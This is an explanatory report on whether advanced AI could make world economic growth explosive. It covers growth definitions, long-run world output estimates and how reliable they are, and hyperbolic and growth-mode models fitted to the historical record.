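# Whether advanced AI could speed up growth across the whole economy, and what long-run growth history shows

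## What would count as a growth acceleration across the whole economy?

Economic growth is the rise over time in the value of what an economy produces. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, far faster than in any earlier era, and some economists and AI forecasters think advanced AI could speed up growth again, perhaps tenfold. They define advanced AI as systems that can do most of the work people now do, including scientific research. Other forecasters expect AI to add a few tenths of a percentage point a year. These views differ partly because people use "faster growth" to mean different things: a single jump in output, a permanently higher growth rate, or a growth rate that itself keeps rising.

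### Output and doubling time

A country's gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services it produces in a year. "Final" means that statisticians count the loaf a shopper buys but not the flour in it, since the price of the loaf already covers the flour. Gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the whole world. Growth figures normally leave out inflation, so if every price doubles and nothing else changes, growth is zero. Quality counts, so a better phone adds more to output than a worse one.

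Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, sets out a second way to calculate GWP, which is to multiply the world's population by average income. This gives roughly the same total because whatever one person spends on goods and services becomes someone else's income. The growth rate of GWP is therefore close to the growth rate of population plus the growth rate of income per person. If population grows 1% and average income rises 2%, the world produces about 3% more. AI systems would not be counted in the population, so any output they added would appear as growth in income per person, whoever actually received the income.

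The doubling time is the number of years output takes to double at a steady growth rate. It equals ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the annual growth rate. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% a year and in about 2.6 years at 30%. Over 70 years, an economy growing at 3% becomes about eight times as large, while one growing at 30% becomes about 95 million times as large. This is a good reason to read forecasts of 30% growth as claims that the economy will reach that rate, not that it will sustain it for a lifetime.

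### Exponential, superexponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises, so the doublings get shorter. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth in which the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, so the formula reaches infinity at a definite date.

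The table follows three imaginary economies. Each takes 24 years to double for the first time, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. In the middle column, the nth doubling takes 24/n years, so the second takes 12 years, the third 8 and the fourth 6. In the hyperbolic column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before it.

| Output as a multiple of the start | Exponential | Superexponential but not hyperbolic | Hyperbolic |
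|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 24 | year 24 | year 24 |
| 4 | year 48 | year 36 | year 36 |
| 8 | year 72 | year 44 | year 42 |
| 16 | year 96 | year 50 | year 45 |
| 32 | year 120 | year 55 | year 46.5 |
| 1,024 | year 240 | year 70 | just before year 48 |
| Infinity | never | never | year 48 |

The middle economy and the hyperbolic one look nearly alike for more than 40 years. Then one starts to grow faster than 30% a year around year 45, and the other does so more than 20 years later. Very different futures can follow from nearly identical records, which is a problem for anyone fitting curves to rough historical data.

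Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review from the research institute Epoch AI, model the yearly increase in output as proportional to Y^c, where Y is the level of output. Growth is exponential if c equals 1 and hyperbolic if c is larger than 1 (the hyperbolic column above has c = 2). When growth is hyperbolic, the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. A hyperbolic curve reaches infinite output at a finite date, which no real economy can do, so the curve has to fail before then, though it may still describe the years leading up to that failure.

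### What output is made from

Economists usually explain output with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. One standard version, which Erdil and Besiroglu use, is

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Here L is labour, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and A is the level of technology. In a bakery, the bakers are labour, the ovens are capital, and the recipes and know-how are technology. Doubling both the bakers and the ovens doubles the bread. Doubling just the ovens raises output by only 23%, because the same bakers have to tend twice as many. Each further oven adds less. If a bakery with one oven makes 100 loaves, then with the same bakers a second oven adds 23 loaves and a tenth adds about 6.

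Davidson makes the same point with laptops. Giving a billion new laptops to the workers who would benefit most would raise world output. After ten billion, another billion would make little difference, because a laptop needs somebody to use it. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, and it is the main reason why adding machines alone has not made growth accelerate.

Economists can't observe A directly, so they measure output, labour and capital, work out how much of the growth in output the two inputs account for, and call the remainder growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Suppose output rises by 3% in a year in which labour rises by 1% and capital by 3%. With the weights above, the inputs account for 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 points, which leaves 1.4 points for TFP. That remainder includes better management, shifts of workers from less productive farms to more productive factories,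 and any errors in measuring the other terms, as well as the technological progress that people often take it to represent.

Capital is an accumulable input, meaning that investing output can increase it. A bakery can sell bread, buy an oven with the proceeds and bake more bread. Land is not accumulable, because investment cannot make the planet larger. A single bakery can add labour by hiring another baker, but it draws that baker from a pool that all employers share, and the world as a whole cannot convert output into workers the way it converts output into ovens. Davidson notes that since about 1880, people in richer countries have chosen to have fewer children even as they grew wealthier. AI that could do a worker's job would make labour accumulable too, which is why much of the case for faster growth depends on it.

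How much extra capital can raise output also depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that follows a 1% change in their relative price. If bakers' wages rise by 10% relative to the price of ovens, and bakeries respond by using 5% more ovens per baker, the elasticity is 0.5. The elasticity is very high for two brands of flour, because either will do, and zero for left and right shoes, because extra left shoes are useless without right shoes to match.

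The production function above has an elasticity of exactly 1, and small departures from that value matter a great deal once one input becomes abundant. If the weights stay at 0.7 and 0.3 and the number of bakers is fixed, multiplying the ovens by a thousand raises output about a hundredfold with an elasticity of 2, about eightfold with an elasticity of 1, and by 43% with an elasticity of 0.5. In the last case, no number of additional ovens can raise output beyond that. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about which of these cases resembles the relation between what machines can do and what they can't.

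Technology also differs from bakers and ovens because it is nonrival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Two bakeries can't use the same oven at once, but a thousand can use the same recipe. To double the bread, an owner needs to double the ovens and the bakers but can keep the same recipe. If the recipe improves as well, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and Erdil and Besiroglu base their leading argument on it. Where investment can increase every input, including labour and the stock of ideas, a given rise in inputs can raise output more than proportionally, which in turn funds a still larger rise in inputs. This feedback loop is the usual way for a model to generate superexponential growth.

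### The 30% threshold and today's 3%

The common benchmark comes from Davidson, who defines explosive growth as gross world product growing 30% a year, ten times the average since 1900. At that pace, each year would bring as much economic change as a decade does now. Electrifying British and American factories and homes took from about 1880 to 1950, and at ten times the speed it would have taken seven years. The threshold applies to total output, so fundamental physics, for example, could advance no faster than now if other activities grew fast enough to make up for it. Davidson stresses that explosive growth could be good or bad for people, depending on how it affects their welfare and the planet.

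Erdil and Besiroglu use a stricter definition, which requires GWP in a given year to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. This avoids counting a mere recovery from a catastrophe as a growth acceleration. If a catastrophe cut world output from 100 to 70 and output then recovered to 95 in one year, it would have grown 36% that year, but the world would still be poorer than before the catastrophe. Under the stricter definition, output would have to exceed 130.

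The threshold for explosive growth is a round number with no special significance in growth theory. An economy whose growth rose from 3% to 6% a year and stayed there would double every 12 years instead of every 23. That would be an extraordinary break with the past century but still far short of explosive growth.

The latest official figures are close to the long-run average. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast world growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, compared with 3.5% in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). In December the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast 3.2% for 2026, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026), from June, gives a lower headline figure of 2.5%.

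Much of that difference comes from how economists weight each country in the world figure. The World Bank's headline figure converts national output at market exchange rates. Its alternative series uses purchasing power parity, which allows for the fact that a dollar buys more in a poor country than in a rich one. This gives more weight to developing economies, which tend to grow faster, and raises the same forecast for 2026 to 2.9%. For 2025, it raises world growth from 2.9% to 3.5%. The choice of weights therefore shifts measured growth by about half a percentage point, which is enough to hide or mimic a small acceleration but not to hide an explosive one.

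### A higher level or a faster rate

A technology can make the world richer without permanently making it grow faster. Suppose AI raises world output by 10% over ten years and then adds nothing further. During those years, growth runs at about 4% a year instead of 3%. Afterwards it returns to 3%, and output stays 10% above what it would have been without AI. Economists call this a level effect. A growth effect is a lasting change in the growth rate itself, such as from 3% to 4%.

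For the first ten years, nobody could tell a level effect from a growth effect using output figures, since both put the world about 10% ahead of where it would have been. After 50 years, the level effect still leaves output 10% higher, while the growth effect leaves it 62% higher. A few years of good growth therefore won't show which has happened. Telling them apart that early requires a theory of where the gains come from and whether they will run out.

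A level effect can also pass the 30% threshold if it is large and fast enough. If automation made the world ten times richer within eight years, growth would average more than 33% a year and then drop back. Erdil and Besiroglu treat such a surge, which they call "possibly temporary", as a separate path to explosive growth. Neither their definition nor Davidson's has a minimum duration, so a forecast of explosive growth is not necessarily a forecast of self-reinforcing growth.

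### What people disagree about

The question of whether AI can raise the growth rate at all is about growth effects. Someone could expect AI to make the world much richer and still answer no, because they think the gains will come once and then stop.

Estimates differ most on how large the rise could be. Xinhua reports that the OECD thinks AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if its use becomes wider and more intensive. Explosive growth would need an extra 27 points. The OECD starts from current levels of adoption, while Davidson asks what would follow from systems that could replace people in most jobs, so the two numbers conflict less directly than they seem to. A reader may accept both, which leaves open whether such systems will exist and what would still limit them.

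The remaining dispute is whether fast growth can stay inside one part of the economy. Uneven growth is common. In October 2026 the IMF found that 32 countries accounted for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The stronger, disputed claim is that an AI laboratory, or an industry of machines that build more machines, could keep accelerating while the rest of the economy continued to grow at 3%.

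Rapid growth in a single industry can soon raise the growth rate of the whole economy. Suppose an industry that makes up 1% of GWP doubles every year while the rest of the economy grows at 3%. In its first year it raises world growth by about one percentage point. If prices stay fixed, it pushes world growth above 30% in its seventh year, even though no other industry has sped up. But prices seldom stay fixed. When an industry multiplies its output, the price of its product tends to fall, which reduces the industry's weight in GWP. Computing power, for example, has become vastly more abundant over the past half-century without coming to dominate world spending.

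The industry also has to keep doubling for those seven years. If it buys its chips, electricity and buildings from suppliers who grow at 3%, it may run short long before the seven years are up, unless it can make them itself. Economists who think it would run short expect growth to depend on spillovers, the benefits that an advance in one firm, sector or country brings to others, so they expect the parts of the economy to speed up more or less together. Those who think it could supply itself are describing a self-sustaining acceleration, a growth rate that keeps rising without growth in inputs from outside.

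## What does the record of world output show, and how far can it be trusted?

Statisticians began measuring national output worldwide only in the 1950s, as the economic historians Bolt and van Zanden explain in a chapter for the OECD. For almost everything before the 1940s, historians have estimated output from tax records, censuses, wages, prices and trade figures. For most of human history, even those don't exist. The claim that growth has sped up over thousands of years therefore depends on estimates based on very little evidence.

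### World output in 10,000 BCE

The estimate multiplies population by average income. The usual population figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million, from a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Nobody counted people that early, so researchers typically judge how many people a square kilometre could feed, given how people got their food, and multiply by the area they lived in. One widely used figure for 300,000 BCE, a million people, comes from multiplying 85 million square kilometres by 0.012 people per square kilometre.

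For income, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses $400 a year in 1990 prices, which the economist Angus Maddison took as the minimum people could live on. The reason for assuming a bare minimum goes back to Thomas Malthus. When food limited population, better harvests led to more surviving children, and the extra mouths brought income back down. World output in 10,000 BCE was therefore

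4 million people × $400 = $1.6 billion.

In 2019 it was $73.6 trillion in the same prices, about 46,000 times as much.

Most later dates before 1500 need another step. Maddison's next figure for world income per person is $467, for the year 1 CE. To estimate income in 1000 BCE, when there were about 50 million people, Roodman assumes that it rose in step with population. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling covers the same distance, population had by then risen 68% of the way from 4 million to the 168 million of 1 CE. Moving income 68% of the way from $400 to $467 on the same scale gives $444, which puts world output at $22.2 billion. Because the $444 is interpolated from population, it provides no evidence about how people lived in 1000 BCE.

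### The main data series

Brad De Long, an economic historian at Berkeley, produced the first series to cover a million years in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998). He noticed that between 1820 and the Second World War, world population grew faster when income was higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth was associated with $1,165 more income per person. He used this relation to estimate income before 1820 from population growth, which puts income at about $340 per person when population hardly grew. In his preferred version, he multiplied growth since 1800 by a further factor of four to allow for goods that nobody could buy in 1800.

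Maddison spent much of his career assembling national figures. *The World Economy* (2001) gives his estimates of world output for only eight dates up to the First World War: 1 CE, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820, 1870 and 1913. *The Maddison Project* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2014) describes how a group of his colleagues set out in March 2010 to continue the work. The group's latest release, the *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Groningen Growth and Development Centre), covers 169 countries and runs to 2022.

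Roodman, who made his series while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined several of these sources together. His population figures come from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey for dates before 10,000 BCE, from McEvedy and Jones up to 1400, and from Maddison and the United Nations after that. His income figures come mainly from Maddison, with the $400 floor for 10,000 BCE and earlier. Joins like this are normal, though a reader sees one continuous line. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* attaches Maddison Project growth rates to World Bank data at 1990, and Maddison's own growth rates to the result at 1820.

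| World output, billions of 1990 dollars | De Long, preferred | De Long, without new goods | Roodman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 0.37 | 1.38 | 1.60 |
| 1 CE | 18.5 | 68.7 | 78.4 |
| 1000 | 35.3 | 131 | 120 |
| 1500 | 58.7 | 218 | 274 |
| 1950 | 4,082 | 5,379 | 5,318 |
| 2000 | 41,017 | 38,282 | 36,806 |

At the dates in the table, De Long's totals without the allowance for new goods are within about a fifth of Roodman's, except in 1300, when De Long's is 40% lower. This agreement is only limited evidence that the totals are accurate, because both series use almost the same population figures and population accounts for most of the change before 1800. The estimates of income per person, which rely on different methods, often disagree even about whether income rose or fell. De Long's estimate, without new goods, rises 22% between 1 CE and 1000, while Maddison's falls 3%. Between 1300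 and 1400, the century of the Black Death, De Long's rises 44% and Roodman's falls 2%. Historians think European incomes rose after the plague, and Roodman acknowledges that his method of filling gaps gets this wrong.

### Growth rates by era

The average annual growth rates below follow from Roodman's figures.

| Period | Output | Population | Output per person | Years for output to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
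| 1,000,000–10,000 BCE | 0.0004% | 0.0004% | 0 (assumed) | 200,000 |
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 0.004% | 0.0002% | 15,000 |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.003% | 950 |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.05% | −0.003% | 1,600 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.10% | 0.06% | 420 |
| 1500–1820 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.04% | 220 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 82 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 33 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 39 |
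| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.9% | 14 |
| 1973–1990 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 22 |
| 1990–2019 | 3.5% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 20 |

For most of this record, output grew because there were more people. Between 10,000 BCE and 1820, output rose about 460-fold, while population rose 260-fold and income per person less than doubled. Output has risen about 100-fold since 1820, with income per person contributing more than population: it rose nearly 14-fold, while population rose sevenfold. Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) gives almost the same rise in income per person, 1,271% between 1820 and 2020, but this is hardly an independent check because both figures are based on Maddison's work.

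Growth did not speed up in every period. It was slower in the first millennium CE than in the five millennia before. It was also slower between 1913 and 1950, a period that included two world wars and the Great Depression, than in the decades before.

The fastest growth came after the Second World War. World output grew 4.7% a year in the 1950s and 5.0% in the 1960s. Growth then slowed to 3.8% in the 1970s and 3.1% in both the 1980s and the 1990s. It recovered to 3.9% in the 2000s and was 3.6% between 2010 and 2019. The World Bank's estimate for 2025, 3.5% on purchasing-power weights, is close to the 2010s rate. Output took 15 years to double from its 1950 level and about 23 years to double from its 1973 level.

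Slower population growth explains a good part of the slowdown. Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Growth in income per person fell sharply after 1973 and then partly recovered, as China and other poor countries began to catch up with rich ones.

### Steady growth in the United States

World income per person can rise because the richest countries advance or because poorer ones catch up with them. Catch-up growth eventually ends, so the long-run rate depends on the richest countries. The United States has been one of these for most of the past two centuries, and its output per person has grown an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with what Roodman calls "remarkable steadiness". At that rate, income doubles every 41 years and rises about 29-fold in two centuries.

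France grew much faster while it was catching up with America. Its output per person grew 1.2% a year from 1820 to 1913, and 4.0% a year from 1950 to 1973, as it rebuilt after the Second World War and closed much of the gap. From 1973 to 2019 it grew 1.3% a year.

The American figures show no real acceleration to match the one in world income after 1820. American income per person kept to roughly the same growth path as railways, electricity and computers arrived. Growth in total American output has probably slowed, because population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If income per person had grown 1.7% a year in both decades, total growth would have dropped from about 4.6% to 2.4%.

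People who expect AI to speed up growth can cite ten thousand years of world history, while doubters can cite two hundred years of history in the United States, the country closest to the technological frontier. The American record is much shorter but much better measured.

### Where the figures could be wrong

The early population estimates are partly guesses. McEvedy and Jones joked about theirs, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Other researchers' estimates are mostly close to theirs, largely because scholars have copied and adjusted one another's figures. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) finds that even Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones's atlas for everything before 1500. De Long warns that agreement among the estimates doesn't make them correct.

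Newer population estimates aren't always more reliable. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) replaced Deevey's prehistoric figures, which he thought too old to rely on, with later ones. One was Kenneth Weiss's estimate of half a million people in the period between 1 million and 500,000 BCE. Roodman went back to Weiss's paper, multiplied its figure for inhabited area by its figure for population density, and got 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that his paper contained a mistake.

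Such errors affect average growth rates less over longer periods, because they are spread over more years. HYDE, a database made for climate research, puts the uncertainty in world population at 1% either way for 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE. If 8 million people were alive in 10,000 BCE instead of 4 million, average population growth over the next ten thousand years would be 0.030% a year instead of 0.037%, a difference too small to matter. But a 75% error in either direction in the figure for 1 CE could mean that growth over the following thousand years was anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.18% a year, four times the rate in the table.

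The early data are also sparse. Roodman has eight points for the ten thousand years before 1 CE, and the first two are five thousand years apart, so a boom and collapse lasting a thousand years could fall between them and not show up. The interpolated incomes are calculated on the assumption that income follows population, so finding that the two rose together before 1500 would mostly reflect that assumption.

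The record is also weak well into the modern era. Bolt and van Zanden grade the national figures from 1, for official statistics, to 4, for estimates based on a range of proxies. For 1820, five of eight world regions get a 4 and the other three get a 3. By 1950 every region gets a 1, although Bolt and van Zanden still consider the African data weak.

Comparing countries' incomes adds another source of error. Maddison estimated each country's income in 1990, adjusted for local prices, and applied its growth rates backwards from there. An error in the 1990 figure therefore shifts all of a country's earlier incomes by the same percentage. It doesn't change the country's growth rate, so it affects world growth only by giving the country too much or too little weight. Researchers have since collected better price data, but using them doesn't necessarily improve estimates of incomes two centuries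 earlier. Bolt and van Zanden (2024) tested the alternatives in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* and kept the 1990 prices as the main basis for early incomes.

New goods are harder to account for, because a price index compares the cost of the same goods in different years and so cannot value an antibiotic in 1800, when nobody could buy one at any price. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of world spending now goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. If three-quarters of the kinds of goods are new, there are four times as many kinds as before, and in some growth models that makes real output four times as large for the same purchasing power. He rightly called this fourfold adjustment "somewhat arbitrary". Spread over two centuries, it adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, raising the twentieth-century average from 3.0% to 3.7%.

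Roodman leaves out De Long's adjustment for better and more varied goods. He argues that goods also improved in these ways between 800 and 1800, by an amount he cannot measure. Applying the adjustment only from 1800 makes growth jump just as the Industrial Revolution was gathering pace, so part of the acceleration in De Long's preferred series comes from the adjustment itself.

Incomplete records can also exaggerate acceleration. In *On the measurement of growth over the long run*, Guthmann (2025) built an imaginary economy in which productivity rises 1% a year in food and 5% in manufacturing. Five ways of calculating GDP put its growth between 3.9% and 4.9% a year. He then supposed that the statistical office recorded only half of all manufactured goods for the first 15 years and 90% afterwards. Measured growth was nearly 30% too low in the first half and only 4% too low in the second, so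 growth appeared to pick up more than it had. Real statistical offices have improved in a similar way. When Guthmann re-estimated output for 57 economies since 1820 by a more uniform method, he concluded that the Maddison Project overstates growth after 1950 relative to growth before it.

### Which conclusions survive

None of these errors is large enough to conceal sustained growth at modern rates in the distant past. At 3% a year, world output would have risen from its 10,000 BCE level to its 1820 level in 208 years, but it actually took almost 12,000. A tenfold error in the starting figure would change the 208 years by only 78. Growth near today's rate could have happened before 1820 only in brief spells, or in places too small to matter to the total.

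The evidence that growth accelerated after 1500 is nearly as strong. If output had grown even 1% a year between 1500 and 1820, world income in 1500 would have been about $70 per person, a sixth of what Maddison thought people needed to survive. Income could have reached that minimum only if the world's population in 1500 had been several times smaller than anyone believes.

The slowdown since the 1960s is probably real, though its size is less certain. Average growth fell from 4.9% a year in 1950–1973 to 3.5% in 1990–2019. Slower population growth, which doesn't depend on price indices, accounts for nearly half of that 1.4-point drop. Mismeasurement could explain the remaining 0.7 points or so only if statisticians now understate annual growth by about 0.7 points more than they did in the 1950s and 1960s, when televisions, jet travel and new medicines were also spreading. That difference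 would be as large as De Long's whole allowance for new goods. Guthmann's correction, however, would make the postwar peak less exceptional compared with the century before it.

The measured American growth rate has been steady at 1.7%. If official figures understate growth by the same amount each year, the true rate is higher but just as steady. It would be accelerating or slowing only if the understatement had changed a great deal.

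The record is too uncertain to show the detailed pattern of growth before 1500. The table's more than tenfold acceleration around 5000 BCE, which looks like the effect of farming, depends on the estimate that 5 million people were alive then. De Long mentions one estimate about eight times higher than the rest. If there were 40 million people in 5000 BCE, population would have grown 0.046% a year before that date, ten times the rate in the table, and only 0.029% a year afterwards. Growth would then have slowed rather than sped up, although the average over the whole ten thousand years would be the same.

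## Which curve fits the record, and what does it predict?

A wrong estimate for 5000 BCE can make a speed-up look like a slowdown, but it has much less effect on a curve fitted to the whole record. Some researchers have therefore tried to fit one equation to all of growth history. The best known is a hyperbola, in which growth speeds up continuously. Another is a series of exponentials, in which growth jumps from one steady rate to a much faster one. A straight line fits productivity in rich countries over the past century surprisingly well. Forecasts from these curves for the middle of this century range from slower growth than today's to infinite output.

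### The population forecast for November 2026

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of world population estimates. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman notes that they evidently picked the day as a joke, but they had a serious argument for the curve's shape. People copy each other's inventions, so a larger population has more ideas to draw on and may grow faster. If people had no effect on one another, population size would not affect the growth rate, and two groups each growing 1% a year would still grow 1% a year when combined.

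On their curve, population was almost inversely proportional to the time left before the end date, so it roughly doubled each time the time left halved. The table compares such a curve, starting at 3 billion people in 1960, with the actual world population.

| Year | Years left | Hyperbola, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 51 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 36 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
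| 2000 | 26 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 16 | 12 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 6 | 31 | 7.8 |

The forecast was very accurate for 30 years, then failed completely. In 2026 the world has about 8.3 billion people, and the population is growing by a little under 1% a year.

A curve can closely match the level of a series for years after it has stopped matching the growth rate. In 1968, when population growth peaked at 2.1% a year, the hyperbola implied only 1.7%. By 1990 it implied 2.7% and actual growth was below 2%, but the total was still within 4% of the forecast because decades of faster growth had put it slightly ahead. The same thing may now be happening with world output.

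### How long a hyperbola takes to reach infinity

The hyperbola follows from a single assumption, that the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

g = s × y^B

Here g is the growth rate, y is output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to output. This is Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, with B equal to their c minus 1. Growth is exponential if B is 0. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles each time output doubles. If B is 0.55, the growth rate rises by 46% with each doubling of output, so an economy growing at 3% would be growing at 4.4% after one doubling and 6.4% after two.

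To find the time left, start with how quickly g itself rises. When output rises by 1%, g rises by about B%. Since output grows at the rate g, the growth rate rises at the rate B × g, which makes its increase per year

dg/dt = B × g²

Now take 1/g, which is about 33 when growth is 3%. Its change per year is −(dg/dt)/g², which is simply −B. So 1/g falls by the same amount every year, and it reaches zero, where growth is infinite, after

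T = 1/(B × g) years.

With B at 0.55 and growth starting at 3%, the curve reaches infinite growth in about 61 years. Growth takes 30 years to reach 6%, another 24 to reach 30%, and only about six more to become infinite.

### Adding chance to the curve

A smooth curve has no room for plagues, wars or lucky inventions. Roodman added them by treating world output as a process with a random element at every instant:

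dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term produces the hyperbola. The second, δ·Y, allows for a constant rate of loss or gain, such as the gradual forgetting of old techniques. In the third, dW is a random step and σ sets the typical step size. Because growth depends on the size of output, a shock that cuts output, such as a plague, also slows later growth and can delay everything after it by centuries. Roodman chose this form for the random term partly because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misjudge how much chance there was in history.

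He fitted the equation to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, using one observation per decade after 1950. His estimate of B is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, which puts it eleven standard errors above 0, the value for exponential growth. Projected from its 2019 level, output becomes infinite at a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Under the fitted equation, the probability that this never happens is one in 10^69. That probability assumes the equation is correct, so it leaves out the most likely reason for the forecast to fail, which is that the equation is wrong.

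When Roodman simulated 10,000 histories from the same starting point in 10,000 BCE, actual world output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. This is a good fit, though he had chosen the parameters to match that path. Among the 20 simulated histories he plots, output explodes by 3000 BCE in one and has still not exploded by 5000 CE in others.

The predicted date of infinity depends little on errors in the ancient data. Dividing the earliest figures by 2.7, and later ones by less, moves it to 2050, and multiplying them by the same factors moves it to 2043. The date depends much more on when the data stop. The median is 2031 if the series ends in 2000 and 2047 if it ends in 2019, so infinity was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019.

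The equation also works much less well for population and income per person, which together make up world output. It gives a median explosion date of 2175 when fitted to population alone, but goes badly wrong for income per person, where the median simulated history explodes by 6600 BCE. Roodman cautions that the equation suits neither series well, since income per person doesn't grow by being reinvested. Even so, the equation fits total output well while fitting both of its components poorly.

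### Why 2047 requires growth of 6.5%

World output grew 3.6% a year in the 2010s. If we round that down to 3%, the formula above has output reaching infinity in 2080, 61 years after 2019. Roodman's date is 2047, only 28 years after 2019. With B at 0.55, reaching infinity by then would require a growth rate in 2019 of 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%. The random term would change this figure somewhat, but not enough to bring it down to the actual growth rate.

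The two dates differ because Roodman's equation predicts growth from the size of the economy, not its recent growth rate. According to the fitted curve, an economy as large as the world's in 2019 should already grow at about 6.5%. The forecast in effect assumes that growth will nearly double immediately and keep rising.

Roodman's own checks show the same problem. For each date from 1600 on, he fitted the equation only to earlier data and calculated the next observation's percentile among the simulated outcomes. If the equation were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, in no particular order. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The four observations since 1990 were all at low percentiles. In a related test using the full data, the percentiles fell at every observation from 1960 onwards. During the Industrial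 Revolution, growth was faster than the hyperbola predicted, and in recent decades it has been slower.

Since 2019, world output has fallen further behind the smooth curve that ends in 2047. On that curve, output in 2026 would be 69% above its 2019 level and growing at nearly 9% a year. At 3.5% a year, roughly the pace of the 2010s and of 2025, it would be only 27% higher, before allowing for the pandemic.

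Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, reports that the model gives an even chance of 30% growth by 2043. Using the same exponent but starting from the world's actual growth rate in 2019 would put 30% growth in the early 2070s. Even that date assumes growth has begun to rise, and each year it stays at 3% delays the date by a year.

### Growth as a series of jumps

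Hanson describes the same history of the world economy as a few growth modes, each roughly exponential and far faster than the one before, rather than as a hyperbola. In a May 2000 version of his paper, he fitted the sum of four exponential curves to world output over two million years, with an average error of 1.8%. The best hyperbola had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. However, the four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has only three, so their better fit is unsurprising.

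He preferred a version with three growth modes and an extra parameter for how abruptly each replaces the last. For comparison, he added the growth of animal brains before humans appeared, which is not a form of economic output.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times |
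| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

Farming replaced hunting fairly abruptly in this model, perhaps because the two competed for land and workers. Industry took over slowly. Hanson attributes this to industry and farming helping each other, with better farming freeing workers for factories and factories supplying better tools to farms.

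A new growth mode can exist for a long time inside an economy while barely affecting it. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Hanson suggests that such networks of specialists may have been an early, small-scale form of the industrial mode. He adds that most fast-growing activities never transform the economy, because they slow down when its overall size eventually limits them.

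His forecast assumes that the next jump will resemble earlier ones. Applying each of the three past speed-ups to the industrial doubling time gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on three ratios, one of which compares brain growth with economic growth. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson writes that the evidence "weakly suggests" a mode within the next century that doubles output in days. The timing is even less certain. Under the three-mode model, if industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived by 1976 or 1996.

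In that model, the industrial mode overtakes the old one in 2020, when the economy's growth rate is the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.5% a year. Actual growth in the 2010s was 3.6%. Hanson used De Long's preferred series, which adds about 0.7 points a year for new goods, but even with that adjustment growth was only 4.3%. Like the hyperbola, the model predicted an acceleration that hasn't happened.

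Roodman later examined what a sum of exponentials implies. Taken literally, it means that every mode already existed two million years ago and only needed time to grow large enough to notice. That is hard to believe of industry, which in the four-curve version doubles every 15 years and became the largest term in 1903. When farming took over around 4700 BCE, the industrial economy would have been worth less than 10^-100 dollars. A sum of exponentials makes more sense if a mode can start only once the economy reaches some minimum size, which Hanson also suggests.

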